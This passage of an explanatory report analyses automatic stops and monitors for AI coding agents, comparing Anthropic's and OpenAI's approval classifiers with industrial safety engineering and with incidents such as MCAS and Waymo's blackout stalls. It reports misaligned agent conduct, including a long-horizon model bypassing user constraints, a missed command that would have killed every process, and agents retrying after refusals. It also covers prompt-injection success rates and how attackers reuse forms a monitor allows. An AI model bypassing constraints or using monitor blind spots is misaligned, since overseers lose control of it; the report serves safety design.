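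The reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, its input includes tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up without changing anything. It can therefore check what an identifier refers to, but it may also be exposed to planted instructions and the agent's own justifications.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions hidden in web pages and other content. Without an approval step, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review reduced this to 5.83%, a drop of about 70%. Anthropic reports that no attacks succeeded against its own models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without an approval step, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review after the test.

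A trigger at the sandbox boundary can't fire on harm inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model that deliberately hides its intentions may also send requests that look harmless.

### Judging a sequence of actions

Both products judge one action at a time, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. It might read a confidential file, write a summary and email the summary to a client. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for such sequences. OpenAI had paused internal access to a model that works unattended for long periods, after the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not captured. Before restoring limited access in mid-2026, OpenAI added the monitor, which checks the whole record of a session as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint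 or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the trigger was false.

Auto mode refuses one action and lets the agent continue without a person, whereas OpenAI's monitor stops all work and waits for a person. This suits a trigger based on the direction of a session, since an agent refused only one action could continue in the same direction. But every false trigger then requires the user's attention and halts work until the user returns.

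To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier taken misaligned actions. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of them and that it judged every miss to be of low severity. It gives no counts, miss rate or false-positive rate. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and they tested the new safeguards together, so the monitor's share of the improvement is unknown. The severity ratings also deserve some caution, because one miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI calls the monitor's first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but it gives no figures for that change.

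*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor designed to fire before the harmful step. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules use these to assign the agent one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The researchers used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often an agent at each level moves to each other level in one step. For example, an agent at "mild" went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. Raising the matrix of these probabilities to the fifth power gives the chance of a violation within five steps, which is 46% from "mild". The monitor calculates this chance separately for each type of task and fires when it passes a threshold.

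In 72 test runs, the trigger caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and fired falsely in 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%). With so few runs, the confidence intervals are wide, at 83–99% for the catch rate and 5–27% for the false alarm rate. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and fired falsely in 38.2% of harmless runs.

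The type of task accounts for nearly all of this. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of 157 technical tasks. A trigger that ignored the agent's behaviour and fired on every communication or data-handling task would barely differ from the monitor. It would have caught 97% of violations, with a false-positive rate of 11.7%.

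The comparison with the language model is also uneven because the monitor uses the same rules that labelled the runs. These rules detect that an email was sent after the agent read sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed that data from the email first, so some of the "violations" may have been harmless. The tasks were also simulated. SafetyDrift shows how to turn a sequence into a probability, but it gives little evidence that an early warning can distinguish a dangerous session from an ordinary one of the same type.

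### How many blocks are correct?

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, so a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. At the March rates, auto mode would block 83 of these and miss 17. It would also block 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. At two minutes per block, a person would need about 136 hours to review all 4,083, or more than an hour and a half for each dangerous action caught.

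The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published the true rate, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks per million actions | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The uncertainty in the miss rate matters much less here. At one in 10,000, about 2% of blocks are correct whether the miss rate is 9% or 30%, though the number of misses rises from 9 to 30.

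### When is a block worth it?

A trigger that is wrong 98% of the time may still be worth having. Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, given everything the trigger has to go on. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a dangerous action through and C_false the cost of blocking a harmless one, and count correct decisions as free. Letting the action run has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when

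*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

When *p* is 2%, blocking is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 48 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block causes one retry, losing a customer database easily meets that threshold, but losing a scratch file probably doesn't.

The 2% is an average over all blocks, but the rule applies to each action separately. Some blocked actions are almost certainly dangerous and others are barely suspicious, so blocking can be worthwhile on average even if many individual blocks are not. Auto mode outputs only yes or no, without a probability, so an operator can't simply set its threshold to the right level. SafetyDrift outputs a probability, and Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the threshold as a policy decision that should differ between, for example, a medical agent and a coding assistant.

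C_false depends on what the trigger sets off. The costs in the table below are invented, including the 100 hours of work for a miss.

| Response | Cost if the trigger was false | Worth it when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent try again | 10 seconds | 0.003% |
| Pause until a person has looked | 2 minutes | 0.03% |
| End the session and lose its work | 4 hours | 4% |

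If a response causes little disruption and can be reversed, its trigger can be much more sensitive. For example, if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, using only the first of auto mode's two stages would catch about 10 more dangerous actions per million and add about 81,000 false blocks. That is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 7,800 false blocks. If each false block causes a ten-second retry, 7,800 of them add up to about 22 hours, and a serious accident could well do more harm than that delay. If each takes two minutes of a person's time, they add up to 260 hours.

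Reversibility of the action itself has the opposite effect, because missing an action that can be undone does little harm. This is why auto mode can skip the classifier for edits inside the project folder. Anthropic has since added sending code or secrets to an outside destination to the actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. That amounts to setting C_miss so high that no estimate of *p* could justify letting the action through.

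### Reaching the handover limit by chance

Auto mode hands over to a person after 20 blocks in total, including false ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 5,000 checked harmless actions produce an average of 20 false blocks. If the errors are independent, about half of sessions that long reach the limit even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Fewer than 1 in 200 reach it within 2,500 actions, and nearly all reach it within 7,500. A handover late in a long session is therefore weak evidence of a problem. With the first stage alone, a session would typically reach the limit after about 235 harmless actions, so a more sensitive trigger needs a higher limit.

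Codex instead ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. At a false-positive rate of 0.9%, 50 reviews of harmless requests would produce about half a false denial on average, and almost never ten if errors are independent. Because the 10-denial limit counts only the last 50 reviews, it doesn't become easier to reach as a session grows longer.

Real errors aren't independent, however. An agent that needs an unusual but legitimate server may run into the same false block several times in a row. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about their infrastructure. Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be unrelated errors, but the same missing context could cause all three.

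The limit also ends unattended runs in which an agent keeps attempting dangerous actions. If each attempt has a 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Those figures again assume independence, and similar attempts probably get similar verdicts, so the real chances are likely to be lower. Anthropic's change keeps long jobs from ending by chance, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts.

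### What should reviewers spend their time on?

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review time was scarce in large codebases even before agents. The 136 hours in the example are more than three working weeks for one person. The cost rule can show which cases are worth reviewing.

Without a reviewer, the software picks whichever option has the lower expected loss, which is *p* × C_miss for allowing the action and (1 − *p*) × C_false for blocking it. A perfect reviewer would remove that loss, so asking one is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. For the average blocked action, *p* is 2%. If a false block leads only to a ten-second retry, blocking has an expected loss of just under ten seconds, and a two-minute review would waste time. The software should block the action and let the agent try again, as both companies' products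 do.

Now suppose an urgent deployment has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Blocking it wrongly would lose four hours, and allowing it wrongly would lose 100. The expected loss is 3.8 hours from blocking it and 5 hours from allowing it. A ten-minute review could save most of those 3.8 hours, so a person should review this case. When reviewers have more cases than time, they should start with those that save the most time per minute of review. In these cases, either mistake would lose many hours and the software can't reliably determine whether the action is dangerous. Actions that are almost certainly dangerous shouldn't come first, because the software can block them without review.

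Reviewers make mistakes, and one who can release a blocked action can undo a correct block. In Yan's experiment, participants approved 46% of the unwanted actions that a model had passed to them. At that rate, reviewers would release 38 of the 83 dangerous actions that auto mode had blocked, so 55 of the original 100 would go ahead instead of 17. Codex limits this risk by allowing an override to cover only one retry of the exact action that the reviewer agent denied. The retry goes through Auto-review again, which can still refuse it.

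When many routine actions need review, OpenAI also advises users to adjust the sandbox so that those actions no longer cross its boundary, for example by giving the agent access to one more folder. Broad exceptions are counterproductive, because a rule that allows every Python command removes most of the protection.

Reviewing blocked actions does not reveal the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. In the example, there are 17 of these among almost 996,000 allowed actions. Someone checking allowed actions at random would need to review about 59,000 on average to find one, which would take nearly 2,000 hours at two minutes each. Checks on allowed actions therefore have to focus on the kinds that would do the most damage, such as deletions and changes to access rights.

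## How do safety engineers analyse an automatic stop?

An automatic stop needs something to observe the agent, a classifier to reach a verdict, and something to cut the agent off. Engineers in chemical plants and on oil platforms deal with the same chain when they protect people from gas and high pressure. They estimate how often the whole chain will fail when a plant needs it, and how often it will stop the plant unnecessarily.

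### Sensor, logic and actuator

A tank may leak if the pressure inside rises too far. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its normal range, and if that fails, a separate safety instrumented system closes a valve. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides such a system into three parts. A sensor measures the pressure, a logic solver (a small computer) compares the reading with a limit, and an actuator closes the valve. For an AI agent, the sensor is the software that reads the agent's commands, the logic solver is a rule or classifier, and the actuator is whatever kills the agent's process or revokes its access token.

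Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern this work. IEC 61508 covers safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, such as oil and chemicals. Under these standards, engineers specify what should trigger each safety function, how fast it must finish, and what its devices should do if they lose power. Engineers also set a limit on each function's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed.

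The standards sort these limits into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function has a PFD between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter, down to between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for SIL 4. To qualify for a level, a function must also meet the standards' rules for design and implementation.

### Failures that stay hidden and failures that stop the plant

A shutdown valve can fail by sticking open. Because the valve is normally open, operators discover the fault only when they test the valve or when the pressure rises. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. If the device's self-test reports the fault, the failure is still dangerous but is now detected, and a crew can usually repair it within hours. According to Lundteigen, self-tests typically catch 80–99% of dangerous faults in controllers, 70–90% in sensors and often 0% in shutdown valves, which makes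 the valve the hardest of the three to check without operating it.

A valve can also close when the pressure is normal. The process industry calls this kind of false trigger a spurious trip. IEC 61508 classes the faults that cause it as safe failures because they stop the plant.

### How much does a second device help?

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive the PFD from the rate of hidden failures, *L*, and the time between tests, *T*. If each test finds any hidden failure and the crew fixes it at once, the probability that a device has failed by time *t* after a test is about *Lt*, as long as *Lt* is small. This probability rises from 0 just after one test to *LT* just before the next, so its average is *LT*/2.

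If the plant has two devices, or channels, either of which can stop it alone, the stop fails only if both have failed. The probability of this is (*Lt*)², which averages (*LT*)²/3 over the interval. With three channels, of which two are needed to stop the plant, the stop fails once any two have failed. There are three such pairs, each contributing (*LT*)²/3, so the total is (*LT*)².

A device that suffers one hidden failure in 50 years on average and is tested yearly has *LT* = 0.02. A single channel then has a PFD of 0.01, so the plant runs unprotected for about 88 hours a year without anyone knowing. Adding a second channel seems to reduce that time 75-fold.

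That reduction depends on the two channels failing independently. But a technician may miscalibrate both sensors in the same way, or a designer may choose a sensor with too small a range and install it twice. Engineers usually correct for this by assigning a fixed share of each device's failures to common causes that disable every channel at once. If that share is 10%, the common causes act like one extra device with a tenth of the failure rate and add 0.1 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.001 to the PFD.

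| Arrangement | Formula without common causes | PFD at *LT* = 0.02 | PFD with a 10% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *LT*/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two can stop the plant | (*LT*)²/3 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 |
| Two of three must agree | (*LT*)² | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |
| Both of two must agree | *LT* | 0.02 | about 0.02 |

Common causes account for about 90% of the PFD when either of two channels can stop the plant, and about 76% when two of three must agree. They lower both designs from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range. With common causes included, the second channel reduces the PFD about 9-fold instead of 75-fold, and adding more identical channels could never bring the total reduction above 10-fold. To do better, an engineer has to reduce what the channels have in common or test them more often.

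Known outages can add even more to the PFD than hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with two more reliable channels, in which a repair takes a month. Hidden failures contribute about 0.00003 to the PFD. If the crew disconnects both channels during repairs while the plant keeps running, that adds another 0.0015, more than 50 times as much. Stopping the plant until the repair is finished would add nothing. When an AI monitor is down, there is the same choice between letting the AI system keep running (fail-open) and stopping it (fail-closed).

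### The same choice changes the number of needless stops

Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that people often confuse. A spurious operation is one device acting without cause. A spurious trip is the whole safety function acting without cause. A spurious shutdown is all or part of the plant stopping without cause. The voting rule, which sets how many devices must act to trigger the safety function, determines how often a spurious operation leads to a spurious trip.

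If either of two channels can stop the plant, either can also stop it by mistake, so the rate of spurious trips doubles. If two of three must agree, one faulty channel cannot stop the plant alone. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate for that arrangement as

6(1 − *b*)²*S*²*R* + *bS*,

where *S* is each channel's rate of spurious operation, *R* is the repair time and *b* is the common-cause share. The first term covers a second channel acting up before the crew has repaired the first.

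Suppose each channel acts without cause once in ten years, repairs take a day, and *b* is again 10%. An either-of-two arrangement then stops the plant needlessly once in five years. A two-of-three arrangement does so about once a century, or about a twentieth as often, and nearly all of those trips come from common causes. Its PFD is three times as high as that of either-of-two if common causes are ignored, but only about 20% higher if they are included.

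The two common-cause shares can differ. In their slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck actuator, which can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too soon. Some formulas in circulation are also wrong. Ye points out that a technical report the oil company Saudi Aramco has drawn on contains an error in its formula for two-of-four voting.

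IEC 61511 requires engineers to state a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, but Ye says they often ignore this requirement because they concentrate on the PFD. He gives several reasons not to ignore it, including that operators may bypass a safety function they no longer trust.

### When every part works and the stop still fails

No device broke down in the PocketOS accident, and the access token and Railway's API both worked as designed. A calculation based on failure rates starts from parts that fail, so it would have missed this accident.

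System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a handbook in 2018, and industries such as aviation, rail and defence use it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four steps, which look like this for the database:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is that customers' reservations disappear. The hazard is a condition that can lead to this loss in the worst circumstances, such as an agent that can erase live data with nobody confirming it. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint: the agent must not erase live data without confirmation.
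2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what can send commands to whom, and what information comes back. For PocketOS, it would have shown that nothing told the user which volume the string "3d2c42fb" referred to.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks how it could lead to a hazard.
4. **Work out why each could happen.** The causes may be technical faults, but also wrong assumptions, missing information, or pressure from a manager. The analyst also asks why someone might give the right command and the system fail to carry it out.

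In the third step, engineers always ask the same four questions about a command: whether it could be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to let it last for the wrong length of time. The table applies these questions to the command "pause this agent".

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible causes | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
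| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent sends a delete command through the API and keeps running | The monitor reads only dashboard activity, has crashed, or can't tell that the target is live data | Send all deletions through one checkpoint; stop the agent if the monitor goes silent; let the monitor look up what an identifier refers to |
| Giving it causes harm | The monitor pauses an agent that is restoring the database during an outage | The rule covers every command that overwrites live data, and nobody told the monitor about the restoration | Register planned work with the monitor; let the engineer on duty lift a pause quickly |
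| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The pause arrives after the delete command has left, or between the two halves of a transfer | The monitor takes longer to decide than the agent takes to act, or has no record of unfinished work | Hold risky commands until the check is complete; mark points where the agent can stop safely |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent resumes after a timeout before anyone has looked, or stays paused all weekend while bookings pile up | The designer let silence count as consent, or nobody is responsible for paused agents | Require an explicit decision to resume; name a reviewer and a deputy; send a reminder when a pause runs long |

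Several of the safeguards against the problem in one row can cause the problem in another. Stopping the agent whenever the monitor stops reporting prevents some missed triggers, but it will also interrupt restorations. Requiring an explicit decision to resume removes the danger of an early restart but makes a long pause more likely. Comparing the rows makes these conflicts easier to see, but STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate which hazard is more likely and which is worse.

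Mylius applies the method to a published sketch of an AI company that lets an agent run research experiments on confidential code while other programs and people supervise it. One of the commands is a team's order to shut the agent down after an attempt to leak the code. The team might not give the order, might give it when there was no leak, might give it late, or might keep the agent off long after fixing the problem.

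Mylius suggests a cause for the late order that no failure rate would include. The team detects the leak but delays because the company wants its research finished. They convince themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The shutdown mechanism works throughout. A better classifier would not prevent this delay, but giving the security staff authority over the shutdown might.

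How much STPA adds is harder to establish. Mylius worked from a sketch instead of a real deployment, explored only a few of the unsafe commands in depth, and didn't compare his results with those of a team using another method. He claims only that a structured search is less likely to overlook something, and grants that other structured methods might find the same causes. The best evidence he cites for STPA's usefulness comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used it to analyse a service's reliability. They found defects that would probably have led to the prevention of at least four major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. This judgment was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software, but two part-time engineers are a small expense for a company that runs thousands of agents.

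### Fault trees, failure modes and layers

Two older methods make good complements. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part can fail and what follows. It is good at finding faults such as an expired certificate that silently disconnects a monitor. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "the deletion goes through", and works back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Lundteigen and Rausand use such trees to calculate a PFD in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*. Fault trees can also expose a common cause of failure. If two monitors read the same log, the tree has a branch on which losing that log disables both.

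Safety engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to judge whether all the safeguards together are enough. In Lundteigen's example of a pressure build-up, the control system first tries to correct the pressure. If that fails, an alarm gives an operator time to act. The next layers are the automatic shutdown, a mechanical relief valve, and finally gas detection and the emergency shutdown of the whole facility. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial problem by each layer's probability of failure. With invented numbers, if the pressure gets out of control once in ten years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, then the pressure gets past both layers once in 10,000 years.

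The multiplication works only for layers that fail independently. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* also requires that a layer be dependable and that people can check it regularly. A human response to an alarm is often not independent. As Lundteigen notes, the operator usually relies on the control system for information and for the means to act, so a fault in that system can disable both layers. Similarly, if the alarm and the automatic shutdown share a sensor that causes half of the shutdown's failures, the operator gets no alarm when that sensor fails. The pressure then gets past both layers about once in 1,800 years, more than five times as often as the multiplication suggests.

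Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands makes it possible to check this assumption for an AI agent. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The difference looks small because the testers caught so few commands overall. They caught 14% of all the commands but only 5% of those the classifier missed, so an analyst who applied the overall rate to the classifier's misses would overestimate the testers' catches there by a factor of about three.

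Those testers were approving prompts, whereas an operator responding to an alarm has been told that something may be wrong. The group in Yan's experiment that reviewed only flagged actions was closer to the operator's situation. That group approved 46% of the unwanted actions, so in layer-of-protection terms the human response reduced their frequency by only about half.

### Which parts of the analysis carry over to AI?

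The formula *LT*/2 describes a device that works until it breaks and then stays broken until someone tests it. Parts of an AI monitor behave this way. Its process can crash unnoticed, its log feed can stop, or the token it needs to pause the agent can expire. Such failures are easier to test for in software than in a plant. A plant operator rarely tests a whole safety function at once, because that would stop production, but a company could send a harmless decoy command every day and check that it triggers a pause. Going from yearly to daily tests would reduce the PFD in the example from 0.01 to about 0.00003.

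The classifier's misses don't fit the formula. A classifier that allows a dangerous command hasn't broken. It would have allowed that command from the start and will probably allow it again, even while it catches others, so testing it every hour doesn't lower its miss rate. The nearest equivalent in functional safety is a systematic failure, a mistake in design, installation or maintenance that stays until someone corrects it. The standards deal with these mainly by prescribing careful design and checking.

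The chance that an automatic pause fails depends on at least two things, how often the monitor is down and how often it misses a dangerous action while running. For current products, the miss rate is almost certainly larger. In Anthropic's March figures, auto mode missed 17% of real dangerous actions, which is above the 10% limit for the lowest integrity level. The 7% miss rate in the later Apollo tests would fall within that level's range, but only for that set of attacks.

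Even this comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, because the PFD limits are for functions needed at most once a year. For functions needed more often, the standards limit dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows at most one in about 11 years. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, of which 100 are dangerous. At a 17% miss rate, the classifier would let one through every three weeks, about 200 times the SIL 1 limit. The standards exist to prevent deaths and explosions, and most bad commands do much less harm, so a company may reasonably accept more misses, but it should do this arithmetic before describing such a classifier in safety engineering terms.

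#### Two monitors with the same blind spot

The voting arrangements do carry over to AI systems. Auto mode's two stages match the "both must agree" row of the PFD table, and they likewise produce fewer false triggers but more misses. Letting either of two monitors stop the agent would reduce misses and increase false triggers.

A second monitor helps less the more misses it shares with the first. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous actions, only 1% get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a common cause, about 5% get past both. Two classifiers built on the same model, or trained on similar data, could easily share that many misses. They may also share misses because neither has the information it needs. A second classifier that reads only the text "python3 setup.py" can't judge the command any better than the first.

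Lundteigen's ideal is redundant systems that use different technologies, such as a programmable controller for one shutdown system and hardwired logic for the other. For an agent, one monitor might read the command while another tries it out in isolation, as Caper does. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions differs even more, because it doesn't judge the command at all. A company can measure what a second monitor adds by running both on the same dangerous actions and counting how many get past both, a number that can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

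Lundteigen and Rausand's causes of spurious trips include a flame detector being set off by reflected sunlight. The detector isn't broken, and a second one of the same type beside it would probably respond to the same reflection. Most false triggers from a classifier are similar, in that a harmless command looks dangerous and a similar classifier will probably flag it too.

#### Opponents

Unlike gas at a valve, people who attack AI agents look for ways around the monitor, and an agent may do the same after a refusal. A miss rate from a fixed set of test cases describes the cases that the testers thought of. If an attacker finds one form of a harmful command that the monitor allows, they can reuse it, and the chance of failure on the next demand is then close to 100%, whatever the average was. A valve's failure rate can hold for years if conditions stay the same, but the miss rate of a monitor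 under attack can go out of date in a day. The miss rate is still worth having, but it needs a date and a description of who was trying to beat the monitor.

### Published applications and standards

Mylius cites earlier work by Rismani and colleagues, who used STPA in 2024 on case studies of narrower AI systems, and several authors who have argued for using it more widely. Yet when he reviewed the leading AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025, he found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no structured method for finding hazards. He recommends that a company start with one or two people and one threat, then compare what they find with its existing list.

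Standards bodies have made more progress on AI in machines than on AI agents. In January 2024, the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC (ISO/IEC) published a technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, that covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects against equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A classifier that pauses an agent is an example of the first. A fixed delay on deletions is an example of the second, and engineers can analyse its reliability with existing formulas because it contains no AI.

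A technical report of this kind describes methods and doesn't impose requirements. A three-part successor, TS 22440, will set requirements, and its published scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, in May 2024. The second part gives guidance on methods and architectures. The third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

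## What happens when a trigger fires too early or without cause?

IEC 61508 counts a needless shutdown as a safe failure because a stopped plant is usually harmless. But stopping an aircraft, a car in an intersection or an agent halfway through moving a database may cause harm. A needless intervention can do damage directly or stop many systems at once. People may also change their behaviour because they expect needless interventions, and users who are tired of them may switch the trigger off.

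### An intervention that kept repeating

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 Max because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled with its nose high. When a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight.

On 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 Max with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described what followed in its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610. On the plane's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta, but they didn't mention cutting the power in their written fault report.

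A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used a switch to bring it back up. About five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS began again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft then hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

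The danger came from repeated pushes. The pilots could correct a single push, but each correction reset the software and allowed it to act again on the same false reading. In the redesign the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

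Requiring both sensors to agree makes a missed trigger more likely, but this is worthwhile for MCAS because pilots can fly without it far more easily than they can counteract it. A monitor on an AI agent could fall into the same loop if it kept undoing an engineer's repair and treated each new attempt as another threat. Once a person has overridden such a monitor, it should probably alert someone else before it acts again.

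### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

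Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and some stood at intersections until somebody answered. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

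Those stops include some caused by ordinary traffic, so their number overstates the effect of the confirmation checks. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that dispatchers had sent at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency warns that its records miss many incidents and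 can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets.

Such a system can cope for five hours and then fail because a queue builds once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 38 requests a minute, waits stay fairly short. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car joining then will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. In a real city, waiting cars may also lengthen the queue by adding to the congestion that makes other cars stop.

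Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for such emergencies. More staff could handle more requests before a queue formed. But Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so many of the requests were probably unnecessary, and preventing those would help more. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert.

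That fix covers only power cuts. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that driverless cars stalled again on 4 July 2026, among the crowds at San Francisco's fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them.

A company that runs many AI agents faces the same problem. If a cloud service fails and every agent that depends on it escalates to a person, the requests will arrive together. A review team sized for an average day will have a backlog when answers are most urgent. The company could group requests with the same cause, so that one person decides once for all of them.

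### A threshold that investors could see

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far, to give investors time to think. China introduced one in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 pm, which triggered a pause. Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the index passed both thresholds within about half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

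*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what economists call the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a trading halt can speed up the price fall that triggers it. In the model, the more optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can keep their debts under control by selling as prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their debts beforehand. As prices approach the threshold for a halt, they sell to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. These sales push prices closer to the threshold, which gives the remaining optimists more reason to sell.

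Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) compared the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which real data don't allow. Their working paper concludes that the circuit breaker itself makes the price more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. The published version adds that volatility rises drastically near the threshold, and that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

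How much of this happened in China is less certain. China's thresholds may simply have been too close together, since an index that has just fallen 5% may fall another two points without any magnet effect. About an hour and a half of trading remained after the first pause on 4 January. If the index moves at random and a typical daily movement is 3%, the chance of a further two-point fall in that time is about 28%. If the typical movement is 6%, which is plausible in a crash, the chance is about 59%. US exchanges have their first two thresholds at 7% and 13%, and for that six-point gap the same calculation gives 0.1% and 11%.

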